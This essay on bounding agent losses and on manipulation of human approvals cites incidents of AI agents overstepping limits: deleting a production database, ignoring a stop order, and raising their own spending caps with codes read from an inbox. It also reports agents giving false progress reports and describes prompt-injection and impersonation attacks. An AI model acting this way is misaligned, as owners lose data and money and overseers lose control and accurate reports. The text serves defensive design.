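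The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage that disrupted the rental businesses that use PocketOS. In Railway's later account, Abdelwahab says that the company recovered all the data from backups it keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. That is probably right, but recovering the data did not undo the disruption to those businesses.

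In all three cases the data was recovered from copies that the owner did not know about or believed to be gone, so none of the owners could have counted on that recovery when estimating the worst possible loss beforehand. Recovery can also depend on how the data was deleted. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer had deleted data from inside a database and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume but not of data inside a database, even though either deletion leaves a business without the data it needs.

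### Transfers that nobody can reverse

Almost none of the money lost in a wrongly approved cryptocurrency payment can be recovered. Marino and Juels (2025) explain why in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. An ordinary payment passes through a bank, which can halt it, freeze the account or correct a mistaken recipient. A cryptocurrency payment is recorded on a *blockchain*, a ledger copied across thousands of computers. Once enough of those computers have accepted a transaction, no single party can erase it. The ledger shows the address that received the money, but not who controls that address, so the payer may not know whom to ask for the money back or whom to sue.

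*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Nik Pash, describes how Lobstar Wilde, an agent he created, gave away far more than it intended in February 2026. A stranger on the internet asked the agent for about $320 of the cryptocurrency SOL, using a made-up story about an uncle with tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of another token, named after itself, to send as a gift. But it checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, and sent all 52 million tokens it held. The token's creator had earlier given the agent 5% of the total supply, but a reset had wiped this from its working memory.

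Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at $441,788 and reports that the recipient sold part of it for about $40,000. The higher figure is the number of tokens multiplied by their quoted price, but selling 5% of the supply at once would have pushed that price down. Pash had given the agent $50,000 to trade with. At the quoted price, it gave away almost nine times that much, so the amount an owner puts into a wallet does not limit what the agent can lose from it.

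The wallet's balance does limit a direct transfer, since an agent with $500 in its wallet can send at most $500. For these transfers, a small wallet is a tighter limit than a credit card, as long as nobody adds money to it.

Losses from *smart contracts* can exceed even this limit. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically under fixed conditions. In a hypothetical case from Marino and Juels, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Usually not even the creator can alter or delete such a program, so it could go on taking money from new victims long after the owner has switched off the agent. The victims would be people who had never dealt with the owner, and the size of the losses would not depend on the agent's own balance.

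Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions. Companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency) can sometimes freeze them. Exchanges can block a thief who tries to convert the money into dollars. Some smart contracts include a way to halt them, and the users of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, have reversed a theft at least once. A principal might benefit from one of these after a loss, but could not sensibly include it in a loss bound, because each depends on somebody else's decision or on the thief's carelessness.

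### What "unbounded" can mean

People use the word "unbounded" for losses that differ in important ways.

Sometimes "no ceiling" means that no contract or law caps the loss. A company whose hijacked agent wires money to a stranger often has no such cap, although it can still use its balance and credit to work out the most it could lose directly.

Sometimes a loss has no ceiling in the sense that, although it will be finite, no one can name a sum in advance and be confident that the loss will stay below it. If an agent emails a file of customer records to the wrong person, the loss depends on who that person is, what they do with the file, how many customers sue and how many leave. A legal cap may not help. If a contract limits the agent provider's liability to $10,000, the provider knows the most it can owe, but the customer still doesn't know how much it could lose.

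Mathematically, a loss can also have an infinite expected value even though each incident costs a finite amount. Rare, enormous incidents keep raising the average as more of them occur. An insurer could not set a sensible premium from past losses, because the next large one might exceed all the earlier ones combined. The world's finite wealth does cap real losses, but an average that is finite only because of that cap is of no practical use to a small company.

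A company's wealth limits how much it can pay for a loss, but not how large the loss can be. If a company with $1 million in assets lets an agent wipe out records that its customers need, and the customers lose $5 million, the company can pay at most $1 million, which leaves the customers to bear at least $4 million. A company that counts only its own possible payments would regard this accident as no worse than a $1 million one, and might take too little care to prevent it.

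### What a ceiling does to the average loss

Suppose an approver, human or automated, wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the requests it sees, and each wrong approval costs the full amount the agent has authority over. If that amount is capped at $5,000, the expected loss per request is $5. If it is $2,000,000, the expected loss is $2,000. To bring the loss back down to $5 without lowering the agent's authority, the approver would have to be wrong only once in 400,000 requests.

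An error rate that low is hard to achieve and hard to demonstrate. By a standard statistical rule, being 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in *n* requires observing about 3*n* cases without an error. That means about 3,000 requests for one in 1,000, and about 1.2 million for one in 400,000. The observed requests must also be similar to those the approver will see in future, and an attacker would try to send ones that are not. Lowering the authority to $5,000 gets the same result without requiring any evidence about the approver, as long as the limit holds.

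The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. At an error rate of 0.1%, a company that makes 1,000 requests a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful approval, if the errors are independent. The company can treat a loss capped at $5,000 as a running cost, but a single loss of $2,000,000 may put it out of business.

This calculation assumes that each error costs the same. Real losses vary, and a few large ones can dominate the average. Suppose that every wrongful approval costs at least $100, and that the probability of a loss *L* greater than *x* dollars is

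P(*L* > *x*) = 100/*x*, for *x* of at least 100.

Half of the losses then exceed $200, one in 100 exceeds $10,000, and one in 10,000 exceeds $1 million. This distribution is illustrative, because there are too few known incidents to fit a curve to, and the victims have seldom estimated their losses in dollars.

The average loss is the sum of what each slice of the loss contributes. Every incident costs at least $100, so the first slice, up to $100, contributes the full $100. The slice between $100 and $1,000 contributes 100 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about $230. The slice between $1,000 and $10,000 is ten times as wide, but losses are only a tenth as likely to reach the corresponding point in it, so it also contributes about $230. Each further tenfold slice adds the same amount, and there is no last slice, so the average is infinite.

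If something prevents any loss from exceeding a cap *C*, the slices stop there and the average becomes 100 × (1 + ln(*C*/100)). This is about $561 for a cap of $10,000, $1,021 for a cap of $1 million, and $1,712 for a cap of $1 billion. In this example, the average depends far more on whether there is a cap than on where it is, although the level of the cap would matter a great deal to a company that could not survive a $1 million loss.

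The formula requires a cap on the loss itself. If an insurer pays only the first $10,000 of each loss, its average payment is $561. But the part above $10,000 still has an infinite average, and someone else has to bear it.

### The case that commerce already has ceilings

Riedl and Desai think that much of the fear about agents is misplaced. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) responds to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who has warned that an agent told to buy something might do so with severe and unintended results.

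In one hypothetical case, an absent-minded historian named Marla asks a shopping agent to find sources on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose cheapest copy costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (The price of a book about flies rose this way on Amazon in 2011.) The agent places the order, and the seller's software requests payment from Marla's card company, which declines because the price exceeds her credit limit. The agent reports that it could not buy the book, and Marla has lost nothing.

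The argument is strong because nothing in this sequence depends on the agent behaving well. The card company doesn't need to know what Marla wanted, and it would also decline the payment if an attacker had hijacked the agent or the agent had invented the task. An agent can act on other companies' systems only through the interfaces they provide, and a sale requires the seller's cooperation. For smaller mistakes, Marla can ask her bank to alert her about any purchase above $250, and she can dispute a charge afterwards. Marketplaces also offer seller ratings and guarantees.

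Incentives support the same conclusion. No seller wants to ship a book that nobody will pay for, and shops will refuse an agent company's orders if too many lead to disputes. Desai and Riedl also observe that merchants solved a harder version of this problem long ago, when they began to trade with strangers overseas. They note that online shops now check a buyer's ability to pay more reliably than a merchant who has to take a human agent's word for it.

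This seems right for a consumer who pays by card. The existing checks will not stop an agent from buying the wrong $400 record player, but they do limit how much Marla can lose in total, and she can know that limit in advance.

But this ceiling exists only because Marla is the buyer. Desai and Riedl mention an agent that sells a company's product for half its value, and in a footnote they describe a business owner who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted. A credit limit on the customer's card does not protect sellers like these. If the agent sells a $200 product for $100, the company loses $100 on each order until it runs out of stock or someone notices.

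The argument loses its main support outside commerce. The check on the book order works because the order includes a price, and because the card company knows Marla's limit and could lose money by ignoring it. The order to delete a volume on Railway's system had no price. The system could not detect whether the volume held a test file or the data an entire business depended on, and the customer would bear most of the loss. The interface was built to carry out any deletion that came with a valid token, so it did not restrain the agent.

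Desai and Riedl recognise that many agents do non-commercial work. For these they rely mainly on *value alignment*, the training that makes language models refuse harmful requests. They argue that a well-trained model is very unlikely to phone in a bomb threat, and that an agent built on it inherits this restraint. This may well be true of bomb threats, but a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse, and deleting a storage volume is a routine request from programmers. It was harmful at PocketOS only because of what the volume contained.

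Desai and Riedl cite a similar case in their footnotes, in which a Meta security researcher's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails despite her instructions. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model operate a user's email, browser and files, and Desai and Riedl note that each additional interface raises the risk of a mistake.

A broader version of their argument is more convincing. They expect institutions to adapt because costly mistakes are in nobody's interest, and Railway did adapt. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, it extended the 48-hour delay on deletions people made through its website to deletions made by agents. Its offsite backups, built for fires and hardware failures, also proved useful against deletions by agents. Hosting companies want to keep their customers, so other providers will probably make similar changes, and the loss from a deletion may become easier to bound.

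This seems less likely to happen for confidential information. The recipient of a leaked file may gain from keeping it, and no company between sender and recipient has a reason to check the file's value. An agent that can read a company's files and send email can therefore cause a loss that neither the company nor its insurer can put a maximum on beforehand.

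## How the person giving approval can be manipulated during an action

Companies often have their agents ask for approval before they pay, send or delete anything. The person giving approval is supposed to catch whatever the mandate failed to rule out. This works only if that person understands what they are approving and feels free to refuse.

Suppose Ruth, who owns a bakery, tells an agent on Monday to replace her broken oven by Friday for under $8,000. The agent looks for suppliers, collects quotes by email and reports to her each evening. On Thursday it asks her to approve a $2,000 deposit. On Friday morning, before the money goes out, an email arrives saying the supplier's bank details have changed. Ruth has to use her judgement at each of these points, and somebody can mislead her at any of them.

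### Who can mislead the principal

| Source | What happens to Ruth | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who has hijacked the agent | Hidden text on a web page makes the agent recommend a fake supplier | Checking the supplier without the agent's help |
| A counterparty or scammer who contacts her directly | A caller posing as the supplier urges her to approve the deposit | Calling the supplier on a number she already trusts |
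| The agent, through a false description of its own work | It says the oven will fit through her door, but it never checked | A log of what the agent actually did |
| The agent provider, which earns commission | The agent shows her only suppliers that pay the provider | Searching for ovens herself |

Ruth gives a real approval in every row. None of the checks in the last column can replace another. For example, Ruth could not learn from a perfect log of the agent's actions that the caller was lying.

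Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, use the term *agent-mediated deception* for attacks in which an outsider corrupts an agent, which then misleads its user. They think people are worse prepared for this than for ordinary phishing emails. People are wary of unexpected messages, but they chose to give the agent a job, so they mostly want to know whether it is done. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, add that an altered goal continues to affect an agent's plans, so hidden text that the agent reads on Monday could influence both the shortlist it makes on Tuesday and its request for approval on Thursday.

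### Setting the mandate

An agent may ask about preferences before it starts, and the answers determine what it can later do without asking. Ruth can easily agree on Monday that the agent should "handle deposits", because there is no deposit yet and she isn't thinking of a particular bad one. The man who let Meta's Muse sell his keyboard misunderstood this kind of setting when he chose "Always".

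In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write their own rules for an agent in advance. The participants, 113 US residents who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of its task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

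One group had to allow or deny every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who decided on every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones, and those with the AI reviewer let through 46%. For the people who wrote rules, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. They felt about as much in control as everybody else.

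Some of these approvals may have been sincere. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rates for the requests people saw fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. It is unclear why writing rules would make people more permissive, but perhaps they felt the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

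### A provider with a stake in the choice

The provider decides how the agent searches, ranks results and words its requests for approval. The provider may earn more from some sellers than from others, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the agent that passed over a cheaper offer. It also has a reason to make requests rare and easy to accept, because customers dislike interruptions.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every stated fact is true. Suppose the agent offers Ruth three ovens, at $7,200, $7,500 and $7,900, and leaves out an equally good one at $6,400 from a supplier that pays no commission. She approves the cheapest of the three, and the supplier charges exactly $7,200. A trusted display would describe this purchase correctly but would not show her the oven that the agent left out.

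She has lost $800. Her budget limits how much she can overpay for one oven, so this kind of manipulation is unlikely to ruin her. But a provider could take a similar amount from thousands of customers, few of whom would have reason to complain.

The agent's manner can make the shortlist more convincing. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* also warns that an agent can sound confident and warm whether or not it is competent, and that this encourages people to delegate more than the evidence supports. In their experiments, Li and colleagues tampered with the description of one of an AI travel agent's tools, as an attacker might, and the agent inflated a price to push a preferred vendor. A customer would see much the same screen if the provider were responsible for the manipulation.

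### Progress reports

Ruth can't watch the agent for four days, so she relies on its evening summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,851 real sessions between developers and programming agents. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the agent's final message made four claims about them. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, judged only by the types of action.

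Besides leaving most things out, as any summary must, these summaries erred towards describing the agent's plan. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report usually matched its work, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An agent that planned to measure Ruth's doorway but skipped this step might still tell her that the oven fits.

Some reports were unsupported. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer intent to deceive. They also do not estimate how common such claims are, because the AI model they used to check them was much more lenient than a human reader of the same logs.

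*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure outside programming. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to misuse a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still read the message on the email company's website. Anyone who relied on Ash's report would have stopped looking for the leak.

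People don't reliably catch such errors when they inspect the work themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a clearer display of an agent's steps to help people find mistakes. The display made people more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Ruth's feeling that she has checked the agent's work is therefore poor evidence that she has.

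### The request for approval

By Thursday, most of what Ruth knows about the supplier comes from the agent, and the approval request may not add much. Some products ask only whether to allow an action, which leaves the user "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Most products show the raw command on a single line. Even when the command is accurate, its effect can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a set-up script. Approving it allows any code in the script to run.

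A request can also look harmless because the harm began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that it breaks the user's rule.

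Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
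| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Rearranging it may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

These figures make it possible to work out how much an approval tells anyone about the principal's intention. Suppose that one request in 100 is unsafe. With the short description, the probability that a request is unsafe, given that the person approved it, is

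(0.01 × 0.55) / (0.01 × 0.55 + 0.99 × 0.917) ≈ 0.006.

The approval reduces the risk from 1% to 0.6%, or to about 0.3% with the best display. An approval is weak evidence here because people approve most things, including many they would reject if they understood them.

The effect may be even weaker in practice. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, whereas Ruth might go months without seeing an unsafe request.

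Li and colleagues came closer to ordinary working conditions by giving 303 participants tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants worked with an agent that the researchers had corrupted, and were asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a general warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real system would have to recognise the attack before it could warn anyone.

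This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. Technical experts did no better than other people. Knowing that a task was risky didn't make participants much more watchful. They rated a tampered medical report as the most serious case, but only 7.3% of them noticed anything wrong with it.

### Routine requests and unfinished work

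People stop reading requests they see all the time. Hossain and colleagues cite older research that found few users pay attention to the permissions an app requests at installation, and that people tend to accept consent boxes that look like familiar ones. Agents can produce far more requests than apps do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users switch off the prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

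Switching off approval requests is understandable. Volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with Hossain's best display, and at that rate 200 requests would take an hour and 50 minutes. A person who spent two seconds on each would finish in under seven minutes, but could hardly be checking them. An attacker who controls the agent can exploit this by placing one harmful request among many dull ones.

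*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, even when it looks like growing trust. Software that uses past approvals to decide when it can act without asking could therefore treat a tired user's habit as a standing instruction.

Effort already spent also favours approval. By Thursday Ruth has been without an oven for most of a week, and refusing the deposit means starting again. Psychologists call the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it the *sunk-cost effect*. The evidence that it affects approvals of agents' actions is indirect. Software practitioners mention delivery pressure, and Li's participants were absorbed in finishing their tasks, but neither study separated the effect of past effort from a wish to be done. Ruth may also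 be right to hurry, since she loses sales every day she has no oven. In either case, someone who wants a bad deposit approved can improve their chances by delaying the request until Thursday.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary they had tried to set. Ruth might refuse a deposit to one supplier because she doesn't want to pay any deposit, while the agent thinks she objects only to that supplier.

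### After the approval

Friday's email about the new bank details might be genuine, or it might come from a scammer who has been reading the supplier's correspondence. Ruth has already decided to buy the oven, so she may well treat the change as paperwork. If a scammer's email persuades her to approve a payment to the new account, she is in the same position as a victim of authorised push payment fraud. If it deceives the agent instead, the agent may change the account number without telling her and use her approval of the original payment to pay the scammer.

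An approval can also refer to something that someone else can edit. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" on which agents were to behave in certain ways. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the rules, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. In this case the researcher deceived the agent, but Ruth would be vulnerable in the same way if she approved "the supplier's terms" at a web address that the supplier controls.

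An approval can become outdated without an attack. Suppose Ruth approves a deposit on an oven because it will arrive on Friday, but the supplier then moves the delivery to the following Wednesday. The amount, recipient and account are unchanged, so a check that compares the payment with what she approved would find nothing wrong.

The agent may carry on even if the approver then tells it to stop. Yan recalls that the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails ordered it to stop, and it kept going. Like the code freeze at SaaStr, such an order is an instruction the agent can ignore unless something outside the agent enforces it.

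### How persuasive AI systems are

A hijacked or commercially biased agent could also argue for approval of its action. The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people comes from studies of politics and charity.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for the topics and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

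In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also gave the AI higher ratings than the fundraisers for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but the technique would be useful to an agent seeking a series of approvals.

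The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI limited to the length and speed of human messages made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. If this carries over to approvals, a long and detailed justification from an agent should not reassure Ruth much.

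Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring in politics, where voters have time to reconsider. But an approval takes effect at once, so Ruth's later doubts would help her only if she could still reverse the payment.

Slow, hidden persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

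Neither study tested whether an AI system can talk someone into approving an agent's action. Like the open conversation, a request for approval requires a definite answer at a definite moment. But Ruth would be spending $2,000 of her own money, which might make her more careful than someone giving away part of a £1 bonus. However, she chose the agent to help her and wants the job finished, which gives her a reason to agree that the participants didn't have.

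Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do gives some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants learned before the conversation that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and saw its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the 60 political issues tested. A law could similarly require a provider to disclose its commissions, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent will not disclose the hijacking.

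### Impersonation bypasses the principal

If an impostor convinces the agent that he is Ruth, she never sees a request, so a better approval screen would not help her.

Shapira and colleagues tried this on Ash, whose owner was called Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number did not belong to Chris and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

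In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to report an invented emergency, claiming that a named person was trying to harm Chris and others. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and recipients began asking about it within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but was blocked by a temporary suspension. Chris had not approved the emails or the attempted post, and nobody could have recalled the emails.

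In a third attempt, a researcher wrote to two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they checked the story by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, and a thief in control of that account would also have said yes. They rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost access to the account could not have regained control.

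*Agents of Chaos* shows that impersonation can work, but not how often. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner before one succeeded. The agents also ran on different models, Ash on Kimi K2.5 and the other two on Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions so it can recognise the owner in any channel. This would probably have stopped the private-channel attack. But an agent that also takes orders by email or phone needs an equally reliable check for each, because an impostor can choose the weakest one.

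## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

Ruth can read every request carefully and still lose money if the agent can approve its own requests or change an action after she approves it. Good technical design can prevent both, and European payment law already requires part of the solution.

### A code that works for only one payment

Suppose a customer in France pays €2,000 to an oven supplier online. Malware on her computer might raise the amount or substitute another account after she has confirmed the payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) addresses this with *dynamic linking*. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the bank to tell her the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also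 protect the information on her screen from tampering, because otherwise she could see one payment while the code authorised another.

She can therefore lose at most €2,000 through that code. But dynamic linking does not establish that the payee deserves the money. A victim of authorised push payment fraud sees the amount and the fraudster's account, confirms both and produces a valid code.

The rule also covers bulk payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, pointed out that one batch may contain thousands of account numbers. Software can tie a code to all of them even though no customer will read them all. An agent that asks to send 3,000 emails at once would create the same problem.

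### Two conditions for an agent's approval

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that the system then executes. Many common forms of approval don't meet both conditions:

- If the agent asks "Shall I continue?" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer, possibly including the agent.
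- A message on the person's phone puts the answer out of the agent's reach. But if the agent wrote the message, the person approves a description that may be false.
- A one-time code does not specify what it approves, so a hijacked agent can ask for the code for one action and use it for another.
- An approval for a whole session leaves the agent free to change the details of each action.

One-time codes can also fail because the agent can read them. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-HITL*, using Circle's cryptocurrency wallet for agents. The owner can cap what the agent spends, and raising the cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave ten language models access to the wallet and the owner's inbox, and ran each test 20 times per model.

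In one test, the agent had to pay three invoices of one cent each, but its cap was one cent a day. Nobody mentioned the cap or tried to attack the agent. Nine of the ten models read the code in the inbox and raised their own cap in at least one run. In one of these runs, the agent raised its daily cap to $5, though it needed only three cents, and then told the user about the change. In another test, the agent's only task was to summarise the inbox, but an attacker had sent emails posing as the owner. Five of the models raised the cap and paid the attacker at least once.

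Losses were bounded only by the wallet's balance, about $10 at the start, though an owner would have taken the bound to be one cent a day. After Breckenridge and colleagues reported the problem, Circle added a warning against giving an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes. The warning is sensible, but many people want an agent so that it can handle their email.

### From tool call to signed approval

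To test what a better approval would achieve, Kodathala and colleagues built one. It relies on a *gateway*, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach into. The gateway holds the credentials for paying, sending and deleting, so the agent can do these things only by asking it. Ruth's $2,000 oven deposit would go through the following steps:

1. The agent asks the gateway to make the payment. It may attach an explanation, but this does not become part of the action.
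2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, with every detail in a fixed format. Two requests for the same action then produce the same text, and a request with an unknown field fails.
3. The gateway computes a *hash* of this text, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of the account number changes.
4. A policy determines whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask Ruth. If it requires her approval, the gateway stores the request and gives the agent only a reference number.
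5. Ruth opens a page that the gateway sends straight to her phone. It shows a card describing the payment, which the gateway has generated from the stored request.
6. She approves with her fingerprint. Her phone then uses a *passkey*, a secret key that it holds for her, to sign the hash together with the reference number and a random number that makes the approval unique.
7. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and makes the payment from its stored copy.

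If the agent returns with a different account number, the hashes don't match and the gateway refuses. The gateway also refuses if the agent presents an approval that has already been used. The gateway itself takes a few milliseconds, so almost all of the delay comes from Ruth.

This would have helped with Friday's email about the supplier's new bank details. The agent would have had to send a new request to change the account on a payment she had already approved, and the card would have shown a warning that she had never paid this account before. She would still have had to find out whether the email was genuine.

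Google's Agent Payments Protocol and a design from Microsoft already tie approvals to exact actions. In the tests, Microsoft's design blocked an action that had changed after approval, and Google's protocol rejected attempts to disguise an amount or redirect a payment. Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented this approach, and their contribution is mainly the attacks and measurements.

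### An email with a hidden recipient

The card has to come from the gateway because a compromised agent could omit the harmful part of an action from its own description. For example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. It then describes the email truthfully but leaves out the blind copy.

An approver who sees only the agent's description of the email has no reason to object. The gateway's card lists both recipients' addresses in its title and warns that there are two. The agent's explanation appears at the bottom, marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

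A gateway that displays the agent's text faithfully is still vulnerable, because the agent chooses many of the details in the request. The agent can push the harmful part of a long message off the screen, or give a field a name that looks like an official label. Some displays also make two different actions look the same. The card therefore makes invisible characters visible, separates the agent's labels from its own, and lists every recipient, account and file that the action would affect.

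The approval card also has to show more than a bank's would. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only the payee and amount, as in ordinary transaction signing, on a simulated person who reads the most prominent details and sometimes misses a change. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter card left out details such as the body of an email or an extra recipient. Payee and amount describe a bank transfer well enough, but agents take too many kinds of action for any two fields to cover them all.

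### What the formal proof establishes

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within the model. They assumed an entirely hostile agent that chooses every request and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message, over any number of sessions.

Tamarin proved that if an action runs under an approval, the person approved that action beforehand. It also proved that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that anyone with the user's public key can verify what the user's phone signed. The main result relies on three assumptions:

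- The person decides from the gateway's part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page that operates the phone's passkey shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign. This has to be an assumption because the phone signs the hash without displaying what it stands for.

Dropping any one of them makes an attack possible. For example, if the person relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a $5 payment to Alice while requesting a $500 payment to an attacker. The person approves what they think is the $5 payment, and the phone signs the $500 one.

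The signature is still valid in that case, which could make matters worse for the victim. As with delegation credentials, it doesn't prove that the key's owner understood what she was approving. But a bank or merchant could use it to show that her phone had signed for $500 to that account, while she would have only her own word that she thought she was paying Alice $5.

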